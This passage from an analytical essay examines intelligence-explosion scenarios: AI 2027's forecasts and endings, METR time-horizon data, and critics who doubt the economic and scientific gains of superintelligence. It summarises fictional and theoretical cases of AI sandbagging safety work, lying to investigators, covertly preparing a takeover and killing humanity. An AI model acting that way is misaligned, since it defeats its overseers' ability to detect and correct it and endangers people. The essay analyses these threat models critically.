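| Milestone | Multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next one | Median date in the simulation | Date in the story |
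|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The multiplier of 5 comes from dividing research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster. Under the waiting formula, that gain alone would speed up research fivefold only if coding took up about 81 percent of the work. They also expect a company with unlimited coders to concentrate its computers on its best projects. The multiplier of 25 relies mostly on surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

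The estimates of human time are very uncertain. For the last step, the 80 percent range runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The simulation's range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. The simulation keeps the arithmetic consistent, but its inputs are largely opinion. Since December 2025, the forecast has carried a disclaimer that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

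AI 2027 has a firmer basis for the years before 2027, where it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It estimates that the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. From October 2027 on, it guesses at the strategy of an AI more capable than its authors.

### Two endings

China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and its leading company stays a few months behind OpenBrain. In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against it. When the team adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some tasks meant to make AI safer, as if Agent-4 had been doing them badly on purpose. Somebody leaks the team's memo, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

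In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins trust by giving excellent advice. This resembles the covert preparation in Bostrom's takeover, except that Agent-5 hardly needs to break any rules, because people keep offering it more control. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty that actually serves their own interests. In 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way.

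In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory and questions them separately, and they tell contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and trains a new model, Safer-1, which has to reason in English that people can read. According to *AI 2027*, this slows progress a lot, since Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20 and Agent-4 had reached 70. The government makes up for it by selling OpenBrain most of the computers owned by its American rivals. The superintelligent Safer-4 arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the other branch. People stay in charge, but a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials holds the power.

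### A million robots a month

Both branches lead to a robot economy in special zones where governments waive most regulations. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so AI 2027 estimates that converting a tenth of its car factories could yield 100,000 robots a month. AIs direct the human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. In the race ending, the American and Chinese zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and most of their capacity goes into building more factories.

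AI 2027 estimates that a robot economy could double in about a year on its own, or faster while it trades with people, mainly because a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. That comparison is a rough guide at best, because a car factory doesn't make its own machine tools, chips or steel, and the economy that does make them takes about twenty years to double. AI 2027 also points out that insect populations can double in weeks, but nobody knows how to build a factory that works like an insect.

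The race ending needs even faster growth than AI 2027 describes. AI 2027 puts the speedup in economic growth at about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 30 times, which would mean doubling every eight months or so. At that rate, the zones would make about 30 million robots between the end of 2028 and early 2030, as many as the cars American factories build in two and a half years. That is too few for the robot economy to have filled large parts of the ocean by then, as it does in the story.

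### Criticism and changing dates

The most detailed criticism concerned the model behind the first milestone, the superhuman coder. That model extends the trend in the length of coding tasks AI can do. In one version, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The blogger titotal objected in 2025 that such a curve reaches infinity in a finite time whatever the starting point. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, infinitely many fit into 45 months, just as they fit into four years in Chalmers's sum. An AI that can do almost nothing today would therefore become a superhuman coder nearly as soon as one that already codes well. Titotal also found little support for the curve in past data.

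Lifland had given this kind of speed-up a 45 percent chance. He accepted that superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be much less likely without it, though he still put the chance above 10 percent. The authors also corrected a graph they had generated wrongly. They explained that they had used the models mainly to check that the story was plausible, and had not derived it from them. Readers could easily have thought the story came from the models, since Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the supplements turned it "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution".

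The year 2027 was never the authors' median. It was the single year they thought most likely for human-level AI, while their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, as *AI 2027* now explains in its foreword. Their dates then moved later and, in 2026, earlier again:

- In July 2025, changes to the model pushed the median for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half.
- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75 percent in July.
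- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it to write code.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

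By August, the authors had accepted much of the criticism of their original method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed the method's "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

### A century in a decade

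*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, describes a similar pace of change without telling a story. They compare the growth of human and AI research effort. The number of human researchers grows by around 4 percent a year, while the amount of thinking AI can do has been growing more than twentyfold a year, because companies run more computers and get more out of each. Once AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers together, total research effort would therefore start to grow far faster than it ever has. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

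The argument holds even under quite pessimistic assumptions. If human research effort grows 4 percent a year, human researchers would do about 1,260 years' worth of today's research over the next century. If AI research effort starts equal to that of all human researchers combined and grows only fivefold a year, AI would do the same amount of research in under five years. Even if progress rose only with the square root of effort, so that four times the effort brought twice the progress, AI would make a century's worth of progress in about seven years.

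MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by asking readers to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. People would land on the Moon in 1929. The first atomic bomb would follow the discovery of nuclear fission by about eight months. The thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would be over in 31 hours, although the leaders handling it would think no faster. The comparison shows why institutions might fail to keep up, but it is not evidence that a century of discoveries could be made in a decade.

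That depends on bottlenecks, which the calculation leaves out. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment would slow research. They reply that some fields need few experiments, that AI could choose experiments better and run them around the clock, and that robots would eventually supply the physical labour. Their replies are strong for mathematics and software. But work that is mostly waiting, like the ten-year drug timeline, could not go ten times faster unless the waits got shorter. Much of the progress since 1925 also consisted of building things, so a full century of progress in a decade would probably need something like the robot economy.

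*AI 2027* cites the paper's pages on industrial growth, which its authors say they basically agree with. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* explains why both accounts expect factories to come later. Better software can run on existing computers almost at once, while a new chip design has to be manufactured, and a new chip factory takes years to build. An intelligence explosion could therefore start with software alone and still need factories to go much further.

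### What a time horizon measures

The coding trend in *AI 2027* comes from METR, which measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the method fits a curve for each AI model that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of that time. The curve has the form

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If b is 1, it succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long. None of this measures how long the AI itself works, which may be minutes.

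A leading model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks by November 2026. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year. The earlier estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling every seven months.

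That is extremely fast, but slower than the trend in *AI 2027*, where by March 2027 AI could complete tasks that take people years, with 80 percent reliability. At the measured rate, public models would by then complete tasks that take people about 60 hours, with 50 percent reliability. They would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, at the same reliability in the autumn of 2028. Companies' unreleased models are probably somewhat ahead.

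The number of hours is uncertain because few people have finished the longest tasks. In an earlier version of the test, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), researchers timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that different assumptions changed doubling times by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

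Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and training works best on tasks of this kind. Kinniment and colleagues added some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These weaknesses matter for *AI 2027*, in which AI has to learn "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, before it can replace the last human researchers.

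*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with records of how AI performs in everyday work at OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, horizons estimated from test scores were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The figures in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as those at either company. This is good evidence that real work is harder than tests. But an 80 percent standard is severe if staff sometimes ask for things that no one could do, since even a perfect AI would barely meet it if a fifth of the requests were impossible.

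### How much AI speeds up AI research

A more direct test of *AI 2027* is whether the companies are progressing faster. METR spent eleven weeks examining this at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, using an index that combines scores on many tests. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since, or 1.9 times as fast. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

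METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the extra speed by October 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Since the story's multipliers cover only algorithms, the equivalent figure in the story is about 2.4, between those of the later versions of Agent-1 and Agent-2.

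So AI seems to be behind the story in the length of tasks it can do but ahead of it in how much it helps. Perhaps an AI doesn't need to finish year-long projects to be a great help to people who divide them up. METR's guess may also be too high. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily tell.

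Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-enabled coups*, separates two conclusions that people might draw. He thinks the study clearly shows that AI will take over AI research sooner than he had expected. Whether progress will then keep accelerating is a different question, and the answer depends on three links in a loop:

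- Smarter AI has to supply much more research labour. Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he used to believe.
- More labour has to produce more research, even if the supply of computers for experiments doesn't grow any faster. Progress has already doubled without hitting this limit, which rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, but the limit could still appear later.
- More research has to produce smarter AI. Here Davidson finds the evidence only slightly more favourable than before.

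An explosion requires each round of the loop to go faster than the last, which is the condition k > 1 in the growth equation. Davidson says it "still could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects fully automated research to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

### Robots so far

Nothing comparable has happened in robotics. China-US Focus' *The Robot Revolution is Upon Us* (2026) describes humanoid robots vaulting, kicking and sparring in a kung fu routine at China's 2026 Spring Festival Gala. The routine shows very good balance, but because it was choreographed, it is not evidence that robots can build a factory.

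The World Economic Forum's *Humanoid robots offer both disruption and promise* (2025) quotes a forecast that China's humanoid robot market will grow from $378 million in 2024 to $10.3 billion in 2029, or more than 90 percent a year. At $10,000 per robot, the 2029 market would come to about a million robots a year, whereas the zones in *AI 2027* make a million a month in 2028. The difference shows how much production superintelligences would have to add for the story to hold. It doesn't refute the story, because the forecast doesn't assume that superintelligences will run the factories.

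Economists' models usually produce far less growth. In a RAND model, widespread use of AI agents raises annual growth by 3.8 percentage points. Added to growth of about 2 percent, that would double the economy in roughly twelve years instead of one.

### When people expect it

In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as a single system that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave such a system only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

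The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind that month. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His forecast changed largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. AI research also uses a lot of mathematics and code, but the progress may not fully carry over, because mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for an experiment.

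The researcher Ege Erdil expects this to take longer. In a debate on 27 November, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. That date is later than the others partly because it is for a different milestone, since a company could automate its own research years before machines could do everyone's job. But in giving only a 20 percent chance before 2029, he directly disagrees with people who expect AI research to be automated in 2027 and superintelligence to follow soon after.

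## What the scenarios share: the premise that more intelligence achieves much more

The scenarios from Good's to *AI 2027* all take for granted that a superintelligence could do far more than people can, though they differ on how long that would take and who would do the physical work. If it could do little that people can't, the date of its arrival would matter much less.

| Scenario | Source of advantage | Who does the physical work | Slowest step | Time taken | End state | Who is in control |
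|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Machines that design better machines | Partly robots | None given | None given | An end to disease, and robots in most jobs | People, if the machine is docile |
| Vinge's prisoner | Thinking a million times faster | Its keepers | The keepers' replies | Minutes, for ten subjective years | Escape | The machine |
| Yudkowsky's week | A million-fold speed-up and a solved theory | Laboratories and a helper, then molecular machines | Deliveries | About a week | Molecular nanotechnology | The machine |
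| Bostrom's takeover | Six superpowers | Human helpers, then its own machines | Covert preparation | None given | Control of the world, then of the stars | The machine |
| Sable | Many abilities and many copies | Human helpers, then robots | Covert preparation | More than two years | Planets turned into computers and factories | The machine |
| Omega Team | An AI that nobody else has | Hired engineers, then robots | Winning trust and elections | Perhaps a decade | World government | The team |
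| Amodei | Millions of fast geniuses | Laboratory staff and robots | Experiments and human trials | 5 to 10 years | Cures for most diseases | People, he hopes |
| *AI 2027* | Automated AI research | Workers under AI direction, then robots | Building factories | About three years | Near-extinction, or wealth under a small committee | The machine or the committee |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Research effort that multiplies every year | People, then robots | Experiments and equipment | Under a decade | A century of technology | Left open |

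### Weeks or years

The scenarios that take minutes or weeks are fast because they leave out nearly all the physical work. Vinge's prisoner needs only one keeper to make a mistake. Yudkowsky's mind waits for a couple of parcels, and then its tools move as fast as it thinks. The scenarios that take years include the physical work, as clinical trials, elections or factories. The Sable story is slow at first, with people carrying out the AI's plans for more than two years, and then fast, with the AI developing nanotechnology in about a week.

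The minds' thinking speed explains little of this. The mind in Yudkowsky's scenario thinks a million times faster than a person, and Amodei's geniuses think 10 to 100 times faster, but if 80 percent of a project is waiting, the waiting formula gives all of them a speed-up of between 1.22 and 1.25. Ten years is about 520 weeks, so to finish a ten-year project in one week, even an infinitely fast mind would have to cut the waiting to less than 0.2 percent of the original ten years.

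Faster thought and more copies would not reduce the number of experiments that must be done in sequence. A mind with higher-quality thought could manage with fewer, because it would choose better experiments and learn more from each result. The fastest scenarios therefore depend heavily on the premise that returns to intelligence stay high far above the human level. Amodei's decade-long scenario depends on this premise much less, since ten million researchers as good as today's best would achieve much of what he describes.

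Davis attacked this premise with his elephants. Other critics have given more specific reasons for doubting it.

### Kelly on thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". His example in The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008) is an early version of the one-week story, from the website of Yudkowsky's institute, in which the proteins arrive by FedEx after two days. According to the site, even humans could probably overcome the remaining difficulties given hundreds of years to think about them, and Kelly regards this as the basic mistake. If a smarter-than-human AI appeared in 2045, he expected "not much" to happen the next day.

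Kelly argues that nobody, however intelligent, could work out how cells age by reading the whole scientific literature and thinking about it, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take months or years, and greater intelligence doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism.

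An AI might try to avoid the wait by simulating the cell. Kelly replies in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out. Checking the simulation against the real thing then takes as long as the real process does. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body.

That is probably true, but leaving things out is often harmless. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead while ignoring almost everything about the Moon except its motion. Nobody yet knows which details of a cell are safe to ignore. Kelly is right that finding out will take experiments, though a better mind might need fewer of them.

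"Nothing new" is too strong, though. The mathematics of 2026 shows how much people can overlook in what they already know, and there may be much to find in old physics and biology data too. Kelly himself expects AI to speed up discovery significantly. He mainly argues against instant progress, so someone could accept everything he writes about experiments and still believe in Amodei's decade, which allows for the same limits.

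Kelly also suspects that intelligence has a limit, because temperature, speed and every other physical quantity seem to be finite. He thinks this limit may be only a short distance above us. But a finite limit could also be far above us, just as the speed of light is about 200 million times walking pace.

### Chollet's conversion ratio

The AI researcher François Chollet, who designs tests of machine reasoning, has offered a reason to think that the ceiling is close. He wrote in March 2026 that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", in posts that the economist Noah Smith quoted on his blog, Noahpinion. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* explains the idea as converting experience into models that also work in new situations. The less experience a system needs to do this, the more intelligent it is. Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a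 ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly a sphere.

His claim is easier to examine as a fraction:

efficiency = least experience any learner could need / experience this learner needs

The result can't exceed 1. If people score 0.8, a perfect learner would need only a fifth less experience than they do, and no machine could get much more out of the same data. If people score 0.001, a perfect learner would need only a thousandth of the experience. Yudkowsky uses a very similar standard of perfect learning and says people are extremely far from it.

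Towell mentions one piece of evidence for Chollet's view: people score about 85 percent on a set of reasoning puzzles Chollet designed to measure this kind of learning. But people wrote those puzzles for other people to solve. A high score shows that humans learn well from a few examples, but it can't show how much better a perfect learner would do, which nobody has measured.

Chollet accepts that machines will be faster, with unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of these advantages from tools. Towell objects that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still consider only about seven of them together, so a pattern that involves all 500 stays hidden. Towell's example is protein folding, which AlphaFold largely solved after people struggled with it for decades. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is also a tool that people built. That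 seems fair, but it makes the ceiling on intelligence less important, because a scenario may not need minds closer to that ceiling if tools like AlphaFold can do what no human mind can.

### Errors that no mind can remove

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, take the point about tools further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. They care instead about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, which people have always gained through technology. They admit exceptions such as chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than play the machine's moves. In many other areas, they expect randomness in the events themselves to cause a high "irreducible error", and they think people are already close to that limit.

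Someone who knows that a bent coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and always guesses heads, will be right 60 percent of the time. A superintelligence with the same information can do no better, but with a high-speed camera it might calculate how each toss will end. So an error that no amount of intelligence can reduce using certain information can disappear when more can be measured.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Since then AI has beaten champion debaters at changing opinions and professional canvassers at raising money. These results make persuasion a less convincing example of a skill in which people are near the limit. They don't refute the prediction about persuasion, because changing an opinion doesn't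 require acting against one's interests and people often give to charity willingly.

Chaos is the clearest case of an error that thinking can't remove. If the error in a weather forecast starts at e₀, doubles every day and makes the forecast useless once it reaches E, the forecast is useful for

T = log₂(E/e₀)

days. That is why measurements a thousand times better add only about ten days. A whole extra month would require measurements about a billion times better. A more intelligent forecaster can build a better model of the weather but can't think the missing measurements into existence.

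Someone who can act is better placed than someone who can only predict. If a navigator's error would also double every day, but the navigator measures the ship's position each morning and corrects the course, the error never grows beyond twice its starting size, however long the voyage lasts. Many of the scenarios describe a mind that steers in this way. It has to notice and correct problems sooner than its opponents can, but it doesn't have to foresee the whole year. Steering requires new information from the world, however, so some of the waiting returns.

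### Sotala on the room above us

The researcher Kaj Sotala makes a similar point about plans in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). He writes that no AI could prepare for every possibility in advance, but that experts at most games can't either, and they win by reacting better as the game develops.

Sotala reviews research finding that people need a field with regular patterns and quick, clear feedback to become experts. Weather forecasters and chess masters work in such fields, but experience does much less for the judgement of stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, whose fields don't offer both. Long-term political forecasting looks nearly hopeless. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and how anyone could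 have known.

Over shorter periods, however, some people forecast much better than others. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project asked thousands of volunteers to forecast events, such as whether Greece would leave the EU by a certain date. It graded them by Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and always answering "50 percent" scores 0.5. After a year the best of them, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25, against 0.37 for the others. That is like always giving the correct answer a probability of 65 percent instead of 57. They were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, and they did better than professional intelligence analysts who could read classified reports.

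Evidently, neither most people nor the professionals were close to the limit. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it doesn't settle it, because they compared AI with trained people and teams. Sotala thinks a machine could outperform the superforecasters because human working memory is so small. Klein found that people's mental simulations usually contain about three causes and six steps, while computer models can contain thousands of variables.

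Sotala also looks for signs that greater intelligence stops helping near the top of the human range. One long study followed more than 5,000 people who had shown ability in the top 1 percent when young. Of the most able quarter, 7.5 percent later earned patents, compared with 3.8 percent of the least able quarter. In a group selected for ability at the one-in-10,000 level, 19 percent did. Better schools and more ambition might explain part of the difference. The benefits of greater intelligence don't seem to level off within the human range, though the study can't show what happens beyond it.

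His best argument concerns what limits the brain. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, the brain uses a lot of energy, and nerve signals are slow. These limits have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be an odd coincidence if the benefits ran out at exactly the level where human biology stopped. This doesn't prove that there is much to gain from intelligence above ours, but it puts more of the burden of proof on people who, like Kelly and Chollet, suspect there is little.

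Sotala concludes that takeovers within days or weeks remain plausible. His evidence best supports this conclusion in fields where a machine can learn from existing records, such as mathematics, software security and human behaviour. He correctly guessed that AI might become superhuman at mathematics by learning from worked proofs. But he accepts that physics would probably need new experiments, so his review lends less support to scenarios in which an AI develops nanotechnology within a week.

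### Smith: gains without a much better mind

Smith takes seriously Chollet's idea that intelligence has a ceiling. He suggests on Noahpinion that AI will become better at mathematics than Terence Tao but may never be much better than a thoughtful person at deciding where to have lunch. He still expects very large gains, because AI combines something like human intelligence with the abilities of a computer.

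The most obvious of these is copying. The number of human minds depends on how many children people have, and birth rates are falling, but a company that wants more AI can build another data centre. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture more land in any city on Earth. Copying produces Bostrom's collective superintelligence without increasing anyone's individual ability, and Amodei's estimate already depends mostly on it.

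Smith's next example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced chips. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, nobody knows how Zeiss does it, including the people at Zeiss, because the knowledge consists of many small tricks spread among employees. Hanson had used this kind of knowledge as an objection to the idea of small boxes that could make anything. Smith thinks AI could acquire it. Workers would wear cameras and sensors, and AI would combine the recordings and keep suggesting small changes to the process. The factory would still have to try out each change, so AI would speed up learning by experience without replacing it.

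Smith also speculates about "cloud laws", patterns that are regular enough to use but too complicated for a person to understand or explain. He thinks human language follows laws of this kind. Linguists failed for decades to reduce it to simple rules, and then language models learned to produce it. Plasma, turbulence and economies might be similar. But language models learned from an enormous amount of text, and nobody has comparable data on most other things. If some of these systems are chaotic, their patterns will also be short-lived. Of Smith's suggestions, this one has the least evidence behind it.

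If he is right, the slower scenarios could remain possible even if individual intelligence cannot rise much above the human level, but Yudkowsky's one-week scenario probably could not, because a week leaves time for so few tests.

### The economy in late 2026

By 2026, AI was solving problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but Smith observed that people were still driving to work and sitting in front of computers much as before. Economic figures also suggest that little had changed.

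In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports. The accompanying stock market boom brought the total increase in GDP to about 0.6 percent.

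These two numbers measure only the effect of spending money on AI. Furman deliberately left out anything that the AI did afterwards, so a country that built the same data centres and never switched them on would get much the same result. Furman writes only that the signs of AI raising productivity are "debatable and not large".

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far and that the recent improvement in productivity probably has older causes. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment, adjusted for how intensively firms use them. That measure grew by 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by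 about 2.5 percent.

Those figures end before the first of the year's famous proofs appeared in May. GDP would also have missed most of the proofs' value, because OpenAI doesn't charge for results like the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. So the figures are weak evidence about the newest models, but they show that several years of rapidly improving AI had not yet transformed the economy.

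### Delay, bottlenecks or low returns

One explanation is that most firms have hardly started. Carollo and colleagues report that the majority use AI lightly or not at all. Interviewed in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng 2026), Furman says that most firms have not adopted AI on a large scale, some have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use it, and perhaps 10 percent have made large gains. He expects the others to follow, and thinks productivity would rise even if the models never improved again. But he predicts that output per hour will grow by about 2.5 percent a year, up from 1.5 percent, rather than the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

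Many economists put more weight on bottlenecks. In an example from The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, research consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI does all the summarising, people still have to do the pipetting before anyone can write the next paper. In an illustration reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the economist Chad Jones calculates that GDP might rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of everything that goes into production.

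A standard formula from economics shows how the gain can be so small. Suppose that AI makes a share a of all inputs free and unlimited, while the supply of the others stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

(1 − a)^(−σ/(1−σ))

where σ, a number between 0 and 1 in this case, measures how easily one input can replace another.

| Share of inputs that becomes free | Growth in output if σ = 0.2 | Growth in output if σ = 0.5 |
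|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 100% |
| 90% | 78% | 900% |
| 99% | 216% | 9,900% |

Jones's figure matches a σ of 0.2. With a σ of 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(1 − a), the waiting formula for an infinitely fast mind. The table probably understates the gains because it leaves out the workers who would move from the free tasks to the scarce ones. It also shows why economists and AI companies can disagree so strongly. Growth is modest if AI can do half of all tasks, but it can be enormous if robots let AI do nearly all of them.

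*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to these "weak links", and cites papers in which economists expect output to be only 4 percent higher by 2040. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline is 4 or 5 percent, which would still be very high for a rich country.

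Software development looks like a case of this kind. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, notes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have benefited. People still do the work that is hard to specify. Narayanan continues to regard AI as a normal technology, but allows that a future discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, could change this.

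The remaining explanation is that more intelligence achieves little in most fields. This can't be true of mathematics after 2026, but it might be true elsewhere. The economist John Quiggin considers something close to it slightly more plausible than AI taking over the economy. In one of the two futures he describes in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves many other fields largely unaffected. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) similarly argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence in every field.

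These explanations can all be partly right, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What firms that use AI heavily should find | What would raise output most |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in adoption | Large gains that grow with experience | More time with the models that already exist |
| Bottlenecks | Some steps become far faster, but whole projects only a little | More laboratories and robots, or quicker approval |
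| Low returns | Small gains even on steps that involve no waiting | New data or more copies, but not smarter models |

Economists can already check some of this. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) lists public indicators in the order in which new technologies usually affect an economy, from better and cheaper tools to wider use and then to higher productivity. If firms use AI intensively for several years and productivity still doesn't rise, a delay between adoption and gains will be a poor explanation. For now, the success of Furman's 10 percent supports that explanation, but if they are mostly software firms, their success is weaker evidence about other firms.

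Low returns to intelligence would be harder to establish. The best test would be to give similar research teams the same data, equipment and time, but give some teams an older AI model and others a much smarter one. In mathematics, a difference in results might show within days. In drug research, the smarter model's candidates would spend as long in human trials as the older model's, so for several years researchers couldn't tell low returns from a bottleneck.

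## What the scenarios are used to argue

People have been drawing practical conclusions from the scenarios since 1965, without waiting for an experiment that could measure the returns to intelligence.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort current experts into three camps in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. The dominance camp expects whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI to keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The extinction camp expects a similar pace of progress but no control over the AI, so that humanity dies out or permanently loses its power. The replacement camp expects AI to take over much of people's work without overturning the economy or the balance of power.

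The first two camps agree about what the machine could do but disagree about whether anyone could control it, so a capability scenario can't show which is right. MacAskill and Moorhouse also have no obvious place in the scheme, because they expect enormous changes but deny that everything depends on control. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge across the three camps.

### Build it soon

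Good never says why survival should depend on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He comes closest when he remarks that it would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely" and hopes that it might solve the problems "created by microbes and men".

Good tried to put a price on the machine. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and valued the machine at a million times that, or one "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would pay more than a thousandth of a keynes to build it, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify the cost. But Good also admitted that "the sign is uncertain". If the machine is as likely to do a megakeynes of harm as a megakeynes of good, its expected value is zero and the calculation doesn't justify spending anything to build it.

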